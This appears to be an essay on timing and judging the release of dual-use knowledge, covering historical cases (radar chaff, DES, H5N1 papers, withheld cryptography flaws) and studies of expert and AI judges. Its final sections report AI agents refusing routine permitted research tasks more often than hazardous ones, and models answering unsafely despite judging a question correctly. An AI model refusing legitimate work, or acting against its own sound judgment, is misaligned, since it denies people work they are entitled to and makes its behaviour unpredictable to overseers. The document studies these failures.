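Sandbrink and colleagues argue that governments already favor low-emission technologies and could take the same approach to risks from biology or AI. Governments could fund safety, defensive and substitute technologies first and delay technologies that increase risk.

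Suppose an answerer knows a new way to force garage doors and also knows a brace that stops it. Burglars would use the method for 20 burglaries a month, and owners would fit the braces steadily over six months. If the answerer explains the method now and the brace six months later, there will be 180 burglaries before every door has a brace. If it explains both now, there will be 60. If it explains the brace now and the method in six months, there will be none. Only the timing differs between the three cases, so judging each answer separately would miss most of what matters. The example assumes that the brace doesn't show burglars where the door is weak, although software repairs often do reveal the weakness they fix.

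Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach can work only if people can predict or recognize a technology's effects and change the timing of its arrival. They conclude that both are "sometimes viable", and that the approach may still help when a harmful technology has already spread widely. In a later version of the paper, they present the approach more modestly, as one way to find policies that then need broader examination.

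Timing is easier to control when a technology depends on something scarce. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States has used that near-monopoly since 2018 to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. An answer that anyone can copy in a second can't be controlled this way, but building what it describes may still require something scarce.

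When Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, he argued that it is probably impossible to stop a technology with great commercial potential, so people should try to affect the order in which technologies are developed. Nielsen thinks this dismisses bans too quickly. He notes that the locks on his house are worth having even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition didn't stop nuclear power, but it seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some kinds by making them expensive to develop.

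Nielsen's main objection is that people disagree about which technologies are defensive. A country with a missile shield may be more willing to strike first, even though the shield looks defensive. Vaccines, which seem clearly defensive, could help a government use a disease as a weapon if it vaccinated only its own side. Some people think artificially cooling the planet would protect us from climate change, while Bostrom has listed forms of it among the technologies not to develop. Nielsen finds that people often deny that such cases are ambiguous, yet some are certain a technology is defensive while others are just as certain it is offensive.

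Opinions about which technologies reduce risk also change. In 2002 Bostrom thought that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was especially worth promoting, partly because it could reduce the dangers of tiny self-copying machines. Nielsen suspects that few people today would say that work on superintelligence reduces risk. He attributes some of this change to which dangers people happened to be discussing at the time.

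These objections are strongest for technologies whose main effects are decades away. Nielsen accepts that it is often reasonably clear whether an existing technology reduces risk, and gives flame-retardant building materials as an example. An answer about a flaw in garage doors already in use is also fairly easy to assess, because a judge can ask the manufacturer how long a repair will take. An answer that opens up a new field of biology is much harder to assess, because nobody yet knows what defenders would have to build or how long they would need. Nielsen recommends that several independent groups assess such cases and repeat the assessment regularly.

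## Testing the judgment against past decisions

Governments, companies and scientists have judged knowledge of this kind for decades, and some of their decisions are old enough to compare with what happened afterward. Five cases, from wartime radar to the cryptography announcements of late 2026, show what people base such judgments on and how often the judgments change.

### Radar chaff, 1942–1943

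During the Second World War, British scientists found that aircraft could blind enemy radar by dropping bundles of metal foil strips. Each bundle returns an echo much like an aircraft's, so the radar operator sees many aircraft that aren't there. The British called the strips Window, but they are now known as chaff.

By 1942 the strips were ready, and Air Marshal Arthur Harris, who commanded Britain's bombers, wanted to use them to protect his crews. Sholto Douglas, who commanded the fighters defending Britain, objected that the Germans would pick up the strips, work out what they did and drop their own on the way to British cities. The War Cabinet sided with Douglas.

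The Germans had already thought of chaff and were holding it back for the same reason, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*. A wartime German timeline on the research page *Düppel considerations* lists a January 1942 conference on countering chaff and a call from the air ministry that October for immediate action.

So each side was hiding something the other already knew. If the War Cabinet had known this, it could have stopped worrying that using chaff would reveal the technique to the Germans. It would still have had reason to worry, because once Britain used chaff, Germany would no longer have held back from using it. The useful question was which side would gain more once both used chaff, and that depended on which had more bombers to protect.

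By the spring of 1943 Harris had a good answer. Most German bombers were in Russia, few were raiding Britain, and the RAF expected its newer radars to cope with German chaff. The War Cabinet agreed on July 15, according to the History Learning Site. The RAF first dropped the strips over Hamburg on the night of July 24, and one German radar station reported 11,000 bombers.

The RAF had actually sent 791 bombers and lost 12. O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* gives an average loss rate of 4.5% for the last five months of 1942, and at that rate the RAF would have lost about 36. The raids on Hamburg that week killed more than 40,000 civilians. Chaff defended the bomber crews as part of an attack on the city.

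The advantage didn't last. German fighters stopped relying on ground radar and hunted by eye over the target, where fires and parachute flares lit up the bombers. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* reports that the RAF lost 47 of 622 aircraft (7.6%) over Berlin on August 31, just over five weeks after the first Hamburg raid. Some of those losses were due to the long flight and to an outdated type of bomber, which suffered worst. But O'Dell cites RAF studies that found a force losing 7% over three months became ineffective, and writes that losses reached unprecedented levels in early 1944.

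The Germans also copied the strips, as Douglas had predicted, and used them from the autumn of 1943. *The Dwindling Threat*, a chapter of the British official history, describes a German bomber force too weak by then for the strips to make a decisive difference. About 50 crews set out to bomb Hull that July, and none of their bombs hit the city.

The July 1943 decision therefore held up well for the British, but it is less clear whether the earlier refusal was right. Harris wrote in his 1947 memoir, excerpted in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, that using chaff in the first months of 1943 would have saved hundreds of aircraft and thousands of lives. According to Weapons and Warfare, Josef Kammhuber, who had commanded the German night fighters, thought after the war that the British had timed it exactly right. He reasoned that German industry could probably have built large numbers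 of chaff-resistant radars earlier but had no capacity to spare by July 1943.

Harris's claim can be roughly checked. If chaff cut losses from 4.5% to 1.5%, saving 200 aircraft would have taken about 6,700 flights, or between eight and nine raids the size of the first one on Hamburg. That is possible only if the Germans had taken at least as long to adapt as they later did. Both men had a stake in the matter, since Harris had asked for chaff all along and Kammhuber was explaining his own defeat.

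The German timeline is evidence against Kammhuber's view. By December 1942 officials had ordered work on countermeasures, and in January 1943 staff at a test site were investigating a promising one. Engineers demonstrated it on August 10, seventeen days after Hamburg. The Germans had known of the danger for at least a year and a half and still had no working defense, so it is doubtful that they would have moved much faster if the British had attacked a few months sooner.

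### A secret kept inside a cipher

The British and the Germans kept chaff secret by not using it, but IBM found a way to use a secret without revealing it.

In 1974 IBM researchers discovered a powerful general method for attacking ciphers, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and studies how the encrypted results differ. The researchers were then designing the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. They shaped it to resist the method but did not tell the public why.

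Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, gave the reasons twenty years later in an IBM journal. After talks with the National Security Agency, IBM had concluded that explaining the design would reveal the method, that others could then use it against many ciphers, and that the United States would lose some of its lead in cryptography.

This protected DES users without revealing anything to attackers. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it also gained from the secrecy as an attacker. No outsider could tell which motive mattered more. Nobody would explain the numbers in the cipher's central tables, and some critics suspected the NSA of planting a weakness there. A Senate committee reported in 1978 that the agency had not tampered with the design, but the suspicion persisted.

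In 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the method, which they had found independently and named differential cryptanalysis. It worked well against several published ciphers, including FEAL, which the Japanese telephone company NTT had introduced in 1987, but DES resisted it far better. When Biham and Shamir changed the suspicious tables even slightly, DES usually became much weaker, so the NSA's critics had been wrong about the tables.

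The secret had lasted about sixteen years, as far as anyone outside the intelligence services knows. Keeping it was clearly good for DES users but bad for people who relied on other ciphers. FEAL's designers were defenders too, and they built their cipher thirteen years after IBM's discovery without knowing about it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders need to understand an attack. In this case, users of a finished cipher don't, but anyone designing a new one does.

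DES eventually failed because its key was too short, which critics had said publicly since the 1970s. Keeping the more sophisticated attack secret did not fix this weakness. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying one key after another.

### The bird flu papers

The next case had a panel of outside experts and recorded votes. The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2005 to advise on research that people could misuse. In November 2011 the board received two papers about H5N1, a dangerous bird flu. One team working in the United States and Japan and another in the Netherlands had each used US government money to produce a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people.

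That December the board unanimously advised against publishing the papers in full. It wanted the journals to print the conclusions, leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work, and find a way to share those details with researchers who had a legitimate need. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) describes the intense controversy that followed.

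On March 29 and 30, 2012, the board considered revised versions of the two papers and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish the paper from the American and Japanese team. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the Dutch paper, but asked for further changes to the text. The American and Japanese paper appeared in Nature and the Dutch paper in Science.

The board gave several reasons. It judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and it had heard new evidence that knowing the genetic changes could improve surveillance of the virus in the wild. It also thought international cooperation against flu depended on countries sharing information freely. The Dutch team had meanwhile clarified that ferrets that caught its virus through the air had not died, which many people had not understood from the first version.

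The National Academies add a legal reason, which is that the government had no power to make anyone withhold the details. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, told the board on legal advice that it could not redact papers. Under a 1985 directive, federally funded basic research stays unrestricted unless the government classifies it. If the government had collected the details without classifying them, the public could generally have requested them under freedom of information law.

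The board faced a different choice each time. In December it compared full publication with redacted papers and a private channel for the details. By March there was no private channel, and the choice was closer to publishing everything or nothing. A member who thought redaction best, full publication second best and suppression worst could have voted for redaction in December and full publication in March without changing any opinion about the virus.

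That reading is generous and explains only part of the change. The six who voted against the Dutch paper had presumably heard the same legal advice. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that the government had arranged the March meeting in a way that favored publication. If he was right, the reversal reflected both the evidence and who briefed the members.

Nobody has publicly reported any misuse of either paper. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued an inventory of known genetic changes in H5N1, so that laboratories could check new samples for worrying ones, and findings like these belong in such a list. Supporters of the research say it also helps officials choose which strains to prepare vaccines against. Critics such as the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch reply that the effect of a genetic change in one strain is a poor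 guide to its effect in another, and that laboratories examine too few samples, too late. It is hard to name an outbreak that health agencies handled differently because of these two papers. The surveillance benefit was worth mentioning in March 2012, but later evidence doesn't show that it was large.

The board was weaker after the affair because a revised charter in April 2012 removed its role in reviewing specific experiments. The board had also asked the government to quickly develop a way to give controlled access to sensitive findings. Five years later, according to the National Academies, no agency had reported using even voluntary redaction under the policy the government adopted after the controversy.

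### Publishing a flaw together with its fix

In 2025, scientists found a form of controlled access that didn't need a government to run it. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has ordered something dangerous. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that AI could redesign proteins of concern so that some of this software missed them. Trump and colleagues cited this study.

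Wittmann and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, handled the problem the way security researchers handle a zero-day. They told the makers of the screening software and government officials in confidence, spent months working with them on improvements, and only then published in Science. The improved software caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work.

The researchers kept the sensitive data and some of the code out of the paper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, holds the material and decides how much of it each applicant may see. The journal accepted this arrangement, although journals normally expect authors to share their data.

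The people who found the problem made the judgment themselves, and the case for publishing was strong. Attackers would learn about a specific past weakness in screening, which would help them little after the repair. Defenders outside the original group would learn that they needed to update their screening software. Secrecy probably would not have lasted, since many laboratories use similar design tools and anyone who compared them with the screening software could have noticed the gap.

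It is too early to say how well the judgment has held. About 3% of the redesigns judged most likely to work still got through, and design tools keep improving, so a repair made in 2025 may not be enough in 2027. The 97% detection rate also comes from computer tests. Wittmann and colleagues didn't make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. Repairing the software also doesn't help with companies that don't screen their orders at all.

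### Two cryptography decisions in one week

The fifth case contains two opposite decisions, five days apart, and one company was involved in both.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a newer kind of encryption meant to survive attack by quantum computers. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the results. One paper describes a new attack, and three support the security of some lattice systems. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack doesn't break the US standards built on lattices, but they expect the attack to improve. They advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards.

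On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. This time they named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, did not affect the US post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

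Both decisions make sense given who the defenders are and what they need. The defenders of lattice cryptography are the experts who design it and choose its settings, and they can't judge how much safety margin is left without seeing the attack. The defenders of the older cryptography are the millions of organizations that use it. They can switch to an existing replacement without knowing anything about the weakness, but the switch takes months or years, and the details would help attackers immediately.

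This resembles IBM's reasoning about DES because defenders get the protection without the explanation, and it has some of the same drawbacks. Outsiders can't check how serious the problem is, and the official statements differed. On December 2 three US agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while a notice from the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) noted that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. An organization that has to fund an expensive change would want to know which to believe. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but also saw no immediate threat.

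The NSA again has interests on both sides, since it urged American networks to switch but also collects foreign communications, some of which may rely on the weakened algorithms. Nothing public suggests that it influenced the decision for that reason. But people also asked whether the NSA had influenced DES to make spying easier, and didn't get a good answer until the 1990s.

Secrecy also offers less protection here than it did in 1974. Announcing that a weakness exists creates what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because other researchers then know that there is something to find and that AI can find it. Two laboratories found weaknesses in the same few months, which is evidence that a third could. Anthropic and OpenAI more or less concede this, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs."

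The question is then whether defenders will switch before someone else finds the same weaknesses. The two companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, at most about seven months after the statement, with critical systems earlier. That is about as long as the lag between leading Chinese and American models on hacking tasks. The real lead could be longer, because cryptography may be harder to catch up on than hacking and the models that found the weaknesses are unreleased. But both companies are rich and well informed, and until recently even they planned to finish several years from now. Most organizations will be slower. Switching also doesn't protect old messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, which stay safe only while the weaknesses remain secret.

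It seems right to judge a decision to withhold by what is public, but withholding does little more than delay the threat. If large organizations treat "no immediate threat" as permission to wait, they will waste that time.

### What decided each verdict

The seriousness of the possible harm does not explain these verdicts well. In 2005 the US advisory board approved papers on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people, and asked only for additions such as an explanation of the public health benefits. In 2011 it wanted the H5N1 papers redacted.

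| Decision | What settled it | Did the verdict change? | What later evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaff | Which side had more bombers to protect | Yes, between 1942 and July 1943 | The Germans copied it but were too weak to profit |
| Attack on ciphers like DES | IBM could protect DES without explaining how | No, until academics published the method | DES was safe from the method, but other ciphers weren't |
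| H5N1 papers | No legal way to share the details selectively, and a lower estimate of the risk | Yes, in about three months | No reported misuse, and a surveillance benefit that is hard to measure |
| AI-designed proteins | A repair was ready before publication | No | The repair caught about 97% of likely cases |
| Lattice results | Designers needed to see the attack | No | A panel found the standards unbroken |
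| Weaknesses in current cryptography | Defenders can switch without the details | No | Too early to tell |

In four of the six rows, the decision depended on whether a fix existed and whether defenders had to understand the attack to use it. Those questions are narrower than which side gains more, and usually easier to settle. A judge who can't estimate how many attackers would use an answer may still be able to find out whether a fix exists.

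The two reversals came mostly from changed circumstances. Foil strips worked the same way in 1943 as in 1942, but the German bombers had gone to Russia. The H5N1 papers changed a little, and so did the options for releasing them. Both reversals were toward release, but two cases are too few to conclude that first judgments are generally too cautious. The decisions to keep the DES secret and to stay silent about current cryptography could each prove too cautious or about right, depending on facts that are still hidden.

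The H5N1 board changed its mind fastest, and it was the only judge whose reasoning outsiders could see and criticize while the decision was still open. Nobody outside IBM and the NSA could challenge the decision about DES, because they didn't know it had been made. A verdict may therefore go unchanged because it is sound or only because it had no critics.

### Why success is hard to score

As far as the public knows, nobody has used the H5N1 papers in an attack, but that is weak evidence that the board was right to let them through.

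The board reviewed six papers between 2005 and 2012, and journals published all six. If each paper had a 5% chance of leading to an attack, which would be alarmingly high, the chance of seeing no attack from any of them would still be about 74% (0.95⁶). If each had only a 0.1% chance, it would be about 99%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should therefore, after seeing no attack, favor the lower one by only 57% to 43%. At a 5% risk per paper, seeing no attack would become surprising, with less than a 5% chance, only after 59 papers.

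Even the lower estimate doesn't show that publishing was safe enough. If an attack would kill 2.5 million people, the figure Righetti assumed for an epidemic, then a 0.1% chance means 2,500 expected deaths. Anyone judging the decision would need to weigh those deaths against the lives saved through better surveillance, which nobody can count either.

Decisions to withhold information are even harder to learn from. If nobody attacks after a judge keeps something secret, the secrecy may have worked or there may never have been any danger, and the outcome looks the same either way. An overly cautious judge can therefore go on being wrong for decades without finding out, whereas one who publishes too much may eventually discover the mistake through a disaster.

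The known cases are also a biased sample. Historians can write about the DES secret because academics found the method and Coppersmith then told the story. A secret that never came out would not appear in any list of past decisions, so such lists probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. They may also leave out secrets that did great harm by keeping defenders ignorant.

Better records would help a little. A National Academies committee found that nobody collects figures across journals on papers that editors reject or change because of possible misuse. One publisher of microbiology journals reported that it rejected none for that reason alone. The committee also concluded that people were not adequately studying or sharing the lessons of past decisions, and that there was no agreed framework for weighing risk, uncertainty and benefit. It attributed part of the problem to experts'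 fundamentally different views of the threat, so two experts could look at the same uneventful decade and judge it differently.

Reviewers can score the facts that a past verdict relied on. In 2013 California health researchers announced a new strain of the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, but withheld its genetic information because no antidote was known. Scientists later found that existing antitoxins could block the toxin. Nobody can say whether withholding the information prevented an attack, but the belief that there was no antidote could be tested and turned out to be false. The researchers could reasonably have withheld the information in 2013, but their reason for doing so disappeared once the tests were done.

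The same method works on the older cases. Douglas predicted that the Germans would copy chaff, and they did. His prediction that this would matter was less accurate, since their bombers achieved little with it. IBM and the NSA were betting that others would not soon find their method, and it took academics about sixteen years. Grading predictions this way leaves out how much harm was at stake, but people who disagree about whether a decision was wise can usually agree on the grades.

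Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen not to say when they found the weaknesses, which makes their decision harder to grade in this way. If outsiders one day publish the same weaknesses, those dates would show how long the two companies were ahead. There may be good security reasons for withholding them now. Once most systems have switched, publishing them would carry little risk and would help the next people making such a judgment estimate how long a secret like this can be expected to last.

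## Measuring how far judges agree

The H5N1 board split 12 to 6 over one of the papers it reviewed, which shows that experts who heard the same briefing can reach opposite verdicts. One vote can't show how often that happens, so researchers give the same cases to many judges who don't confer and compare their verdicts.

### Eighteen reviewers and four projects

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, did this with research that people might misuse. In 2021 they recruited 18 experienced reviewers of such research and 49 students of synthetic biology, which is the engineering of living things. The cases were four real projects from iGEM, a yearly competition for student teams:

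- using insects to spread viruses that protect crops from bacteria;
- adding new building blocks to the ones cells use to make proteins;
- making a fungus better at killing cockroaches;
- getting bacteria to produce psilocybin, a hallucinogen that researchers are studying as a treatment for mental illness.

Each participant read a four-to-eight-page packet about a project and worked through questions adapted from a US government guide, such as how someone might misuse the work and how likely that was. They then rated the overall risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and said which of eight measures the team should take, from extra training to stopping the work. Eight to 11 experts and 27 to 30 students assessed each project.

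For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five levels. Experts also disagreed about which measures to recommend. Two experts who reviewed the same project agreed on about 60% of the eight measures on average. This is barely better than chance, since the experts recommended about 2.4 measures per project, and two people who picked measures at random at that rate would agree on about 58% of them.

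The experts agreed more (81%) about the two most drastic steps, changing the project or stopping it, mostly because few recommended either. Even so, two of eight experts wanted to stop the insect project, and one of eight wanted to stop the psilocybin project.

US policy asks institutions to review such research in groups of at least five. Greene and colleagues calculated that if a quarter of all experts would stop the insect project, a random group of five has a 24% chance of including none of them. For the psilocybin project the chance is 51%. By the same reasoning, if two institutions each reviewed the insect project, there is about a 36% chance that only one of the two groups would include an expert who wanted to stop it. Eight experts are a small sample, and if one of them had changed their mind, the share who would stop a project would in some cases have halved or doubled.

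The experts' ratings varied as much as the students' did, but on average they rated the projects about 0.6 points less risky. Most of that gap came from the psilocybin project, which experts rated 1.8 and students 3.5. Greene and colleagues suspect that the two groups may have had different ideas about whether making an illegal drug counts as this kind of misuse. If so, they were answering different questions, as the British and French did over tanks at Geneva. Even when experts were given the official definition, their estimates of the share of synthetic biology research that might raise such concerns ranged from 3% to 100%.

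The students rated each project before and after working through the guide's questions, and their average rating hardly changed. Individual students may have changed their ratings in opposite directions, but the group as a whole became neither more cautious nor more confident.

Real review groups probably disagree less than this. Their members talk to each other and can ask the researchers for more information, whereas several participants complained that they had too little. The four projects were also neither obviously dangerous nor obviously safe, because the competition bans the most dangerous work and Greene and colleagues picked projects that raised some concern. Judges are mainly needed for unclear cases like these, though.

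The study measured perceived risk, which is only part of the offense-defense balance. A reviewer who rated a project's risk at 4 might still have thought that it helped defenders more. Participants also rated benefits, and the experts' averages were close, at 2.50 for benefit and 2.32 for risk. But those benefits included better crops and new medicines as well as protection against attack. If a judge estimates each side's gain and subtracts one from the other, the error in the difference is about 1.4 times as large as the error in either estimate, provided the two errors are equally large and unrelated. Verdicts about the balance could therefore vary more than these ratings.

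### What a panel's background does to its answer

Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the bioweapons threat*, asked whether experts agree about the danger of biological weapons. They questioned 59 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* reports that the experts' opinions varied on questions such as who was most likely to attack and whether intelligence agencies would foresee an attack.

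Some of the differences followed the experts' backgrounds. On many questions, those trained as biologists thought an attack less likely than the others did, and experts over 50 thought it more likely than younger ones. The biologists may have known more about how hard such weapons are to make, and the older experts may have remembered the weapons programs of the Cold War. Either way, an official who picks a panel of young biologists will tend to get a lower estimate of the risk than one who picks older security specialists, whatever case the panel is judging.

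Later researchers asked a narrower question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change if language models gained particular abilities or if particular safeguards were in place. Estimating these changes is closer to judging an answer, because two experts who disagree about the overall danger can still agree on whether one change would raise or lower it.

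### Three views of AI and hacking in 2026

Computer security experts disagree about which side AI helps more. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the view of Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He argues that attackers get a clear signal when an attack works, and automated tools do well with clear signals. Defenders often can't tell whether a measure has worked. They also act on live systems, where a bad repair can cut off a company's staff as completely as an attack would. So a human has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down.

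Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders gain from wide access to AI. They far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Saxe thinks defenders are already losing, which gives them a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. A skilled and well-funded team of attackers has less to gain because it can already break into any organization it chooses.

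The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves the question open. According to the report, the balance depends partly on choices about who gets access to models, what research receives funding and what standards AI products must meet. For example, defenders in critical industries hesitate to use AI tools because there is no standard way to check their quality, a problem attackers don't have.

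Much of the disagreement comes from a few estimates:

- **How fast defenders can adopt AI.** Saxe expects them to hurry because they are losing. Chismon expects them to go slowly because their mistakes are expensive.
- **What attackers have already.** Saxe puts models that anyone can download only a few months behind the best ones, so restricting the best ones would deny attackers little. Chismon's argument doesn't depend on this.
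- **Which part of defense matters most.** Saxe's best examples concern finding flaws in software before its release, when a mistake does little damage. Chismon's concern running a network that people are using.

Chismon and Saxe could both be largely right if AI helps software makers quickly but helps the organizations that use the software slowly. They also answer slightly different questions, since Chismon predicts what will happen and Saxe argues about what companies and governments should release.

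Evidence from actual attacks hasn't settled the disagreement. Martin notes that software makers have issued repairs at record rates but that nobody has seen a comparable rise in attacks. Saxe takes the lack of a crisis as a sign that the danger is overstated, while someone who agrees with Chismon can say that the attacks are still to come. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it is rarely possible to tell from records of attacks whether AI caused a trend.

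General arguments don't settle it either. The October 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives one for each side. An attacker needs only one flaw that defenders have missed, but usually has to take several steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice. Both arguments are true, but we can't tell from them how much each one matters. The same update cites an NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI will almost certainly make attacks more effective, while also offering an opportunity for defensive tools. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint post with the NCSC on how AI could bring "game-changing improvements for defence".

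One experiment tested part of Chismon's argument. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between two teams of AI agents. On each team, one agent defended the team's own computer and another attacked the opponent's identical one. Whether offense or defense did better depended on what counted as a successful defense.

| What counts as success | Share of the 46 teams that managed it |
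|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the other team's computer | 28.3% |
| Defense: repairing at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defense: repairing a flaw and keeping every service running | 23.9% |
| Defense: the same, with no intruder getting in | 15.2% |

Defense was clearly ahead under its loosest definition. When defenders also had to keep services running, the lead disappeared, and the remaining differences were too small to establish with 46 teams. That supports Chismon's point about live systems. But attack was loosely defined too, because getting into a computer is only the start. Only three of the 11 matches with a winner were won by capturing the files that proved a deeper intrusion. The agents also ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that newer ones have far surpassed, so the experiment is better evidence of how definitions affect the result than of which side is ahead now.

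### AI systems as judges

An answerer would have to make these judgments itself or leave them to another AI system. Researchers have tested AI judges on related questions, mainly how harmful an answer is and whether a model should refuse. None of the tests covers which side an answer helps more.

In *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral students with expertise in the subject each assessed 173 exchanges about dangerous scientific topics, spending about an hour and a half on each exchange. They separately scored how completely the answer would let someone carry out the harmful act and how much it added to what is already public. The second score resembles counterfactual possession. Then they gave each answer a single score for overall harm.

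Li and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The students reached 0.81 for completeness and 0.77 for what the answer added, but only 0.57 for overall harm. Because they had just scored the two parts, most of the extra disagreement probably came from how they weighed one part against the other. Li and colleagues avoid this disagreement by combining the two parts with a formula that weights them equally. The formula produces agreement only because judges no longer choose the weights.

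AI judges also did better when they followed steps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 for agreement with the experts, on a similar scale, when asked directly how much an answer added to public knowledge. It scored 0.72 when it first listed the answer's claims, searched for each one and considered how hard it would be to combine them. With the same steps, a much smaller downloadable model, Qwen3.5-35B, rose from 0.31 to 0.74. On this task, the procedure mattered more than the choice between these two models.

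Agreement was higher still on a narrower question. In *BioDisclose* (2026), human judges sorted biomedical answers into four levels by how much restricted detail they disclosed, and reached 0.93 on another agreement scale. An AI judge matched their settled verdicts 91.2% of the time. Its most serious errors came at the boundary between general background and usable detail, where a short answer may disclose more that matters than a long, technical one. The studies used different material and statistics, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but agreement seems to fall as the question gets broader.

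Tests of whether models refuse are closer to what an answerer would do in practice. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 questions about designing proteins to 19 models. The questions came in sets of three that kept the task the same but changed the target, which was a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or one under strict legal control. Given identical questions, the models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the time. Companies choose how strict to be, so this spread reflects policy as well as judgment. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the three kinds of target apart, but it ranked only seventh for how often it refused.

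Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, tested whether AI agents refuse the right tasks. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. One fictional task is to produce an unnamed protein that the agent can identify as a toxin by examining the attached file. One routine task resembles work on an antivenom. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software around it.

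The agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from automatic filters that act before the model starts reasoning about the request. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters respond to alarming words, which were common in the routine tasks but which the writers of the hazardous tasks had avoided. Wintermute and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates. This is weaker evidence, because a stricter system would refuse more of everything even if it judged well.

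GPT-5.5 and Grok caught about 15% to 20% of the hazards when asked to judge whether a task was acceptable, up from 13% when asked to do it. The gain was small, and the filters blocked so many runs that few real judgments remained to count.

### Whether verdicts survive rewording

If a judge's verdict depends on how a question is worded, the judge is responding partly to something other than the knowledge. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 ambiguous questions that both honest and malicious people might ask, and worded each in five ways. They gave every version to 20 models, and an AI grader decided whether each answer was safe.

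On average, a model answered all five wordings safely for 53% of the questions and all five unsafely for 21%. For the remaining 25%, it answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. Some of that variation may have nothing to do with wording, because many of the models give somewhat different answers each time they are asked the same question. On a scale from 0 to 3, the grader's severity scores for these ambiguous questions differed from human judges' scores by 0.78 on average, while the humans differed from one another by 0.56.

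Uppaal and colleagues then took the questions that a model had answered unsafely and asked the same model what kind of answer would be appropriate. Some models, notably GPT-5.4, often recommended a limited answer or a refusal. In those cases the model had judged the question correctly but still answered it unsafely, so testing a model's judgments isn't enough to predict what information it will release.

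A judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested twelve versions of the instructions for deciding whether an answer was harmful, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Under each version, it judged six models' answers to 400 requests, including its own. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Versions that differed only in phrasing produced shares up to 20 points apart.

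The range was much smaller for the topics that matter most here, at 4.3 points for chemistry and biology and 3.5 points for cybercrime. The judge called about 15% of the cybercrime answers harmful on average, so 3.5 points is a modest shift. But the average for chemistry and biology was only 5.5%, so a shift of 4.3 points could nearly double or halve the number of answers the judge called harmful. Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison, so we can't tell from the experiment which version was right.

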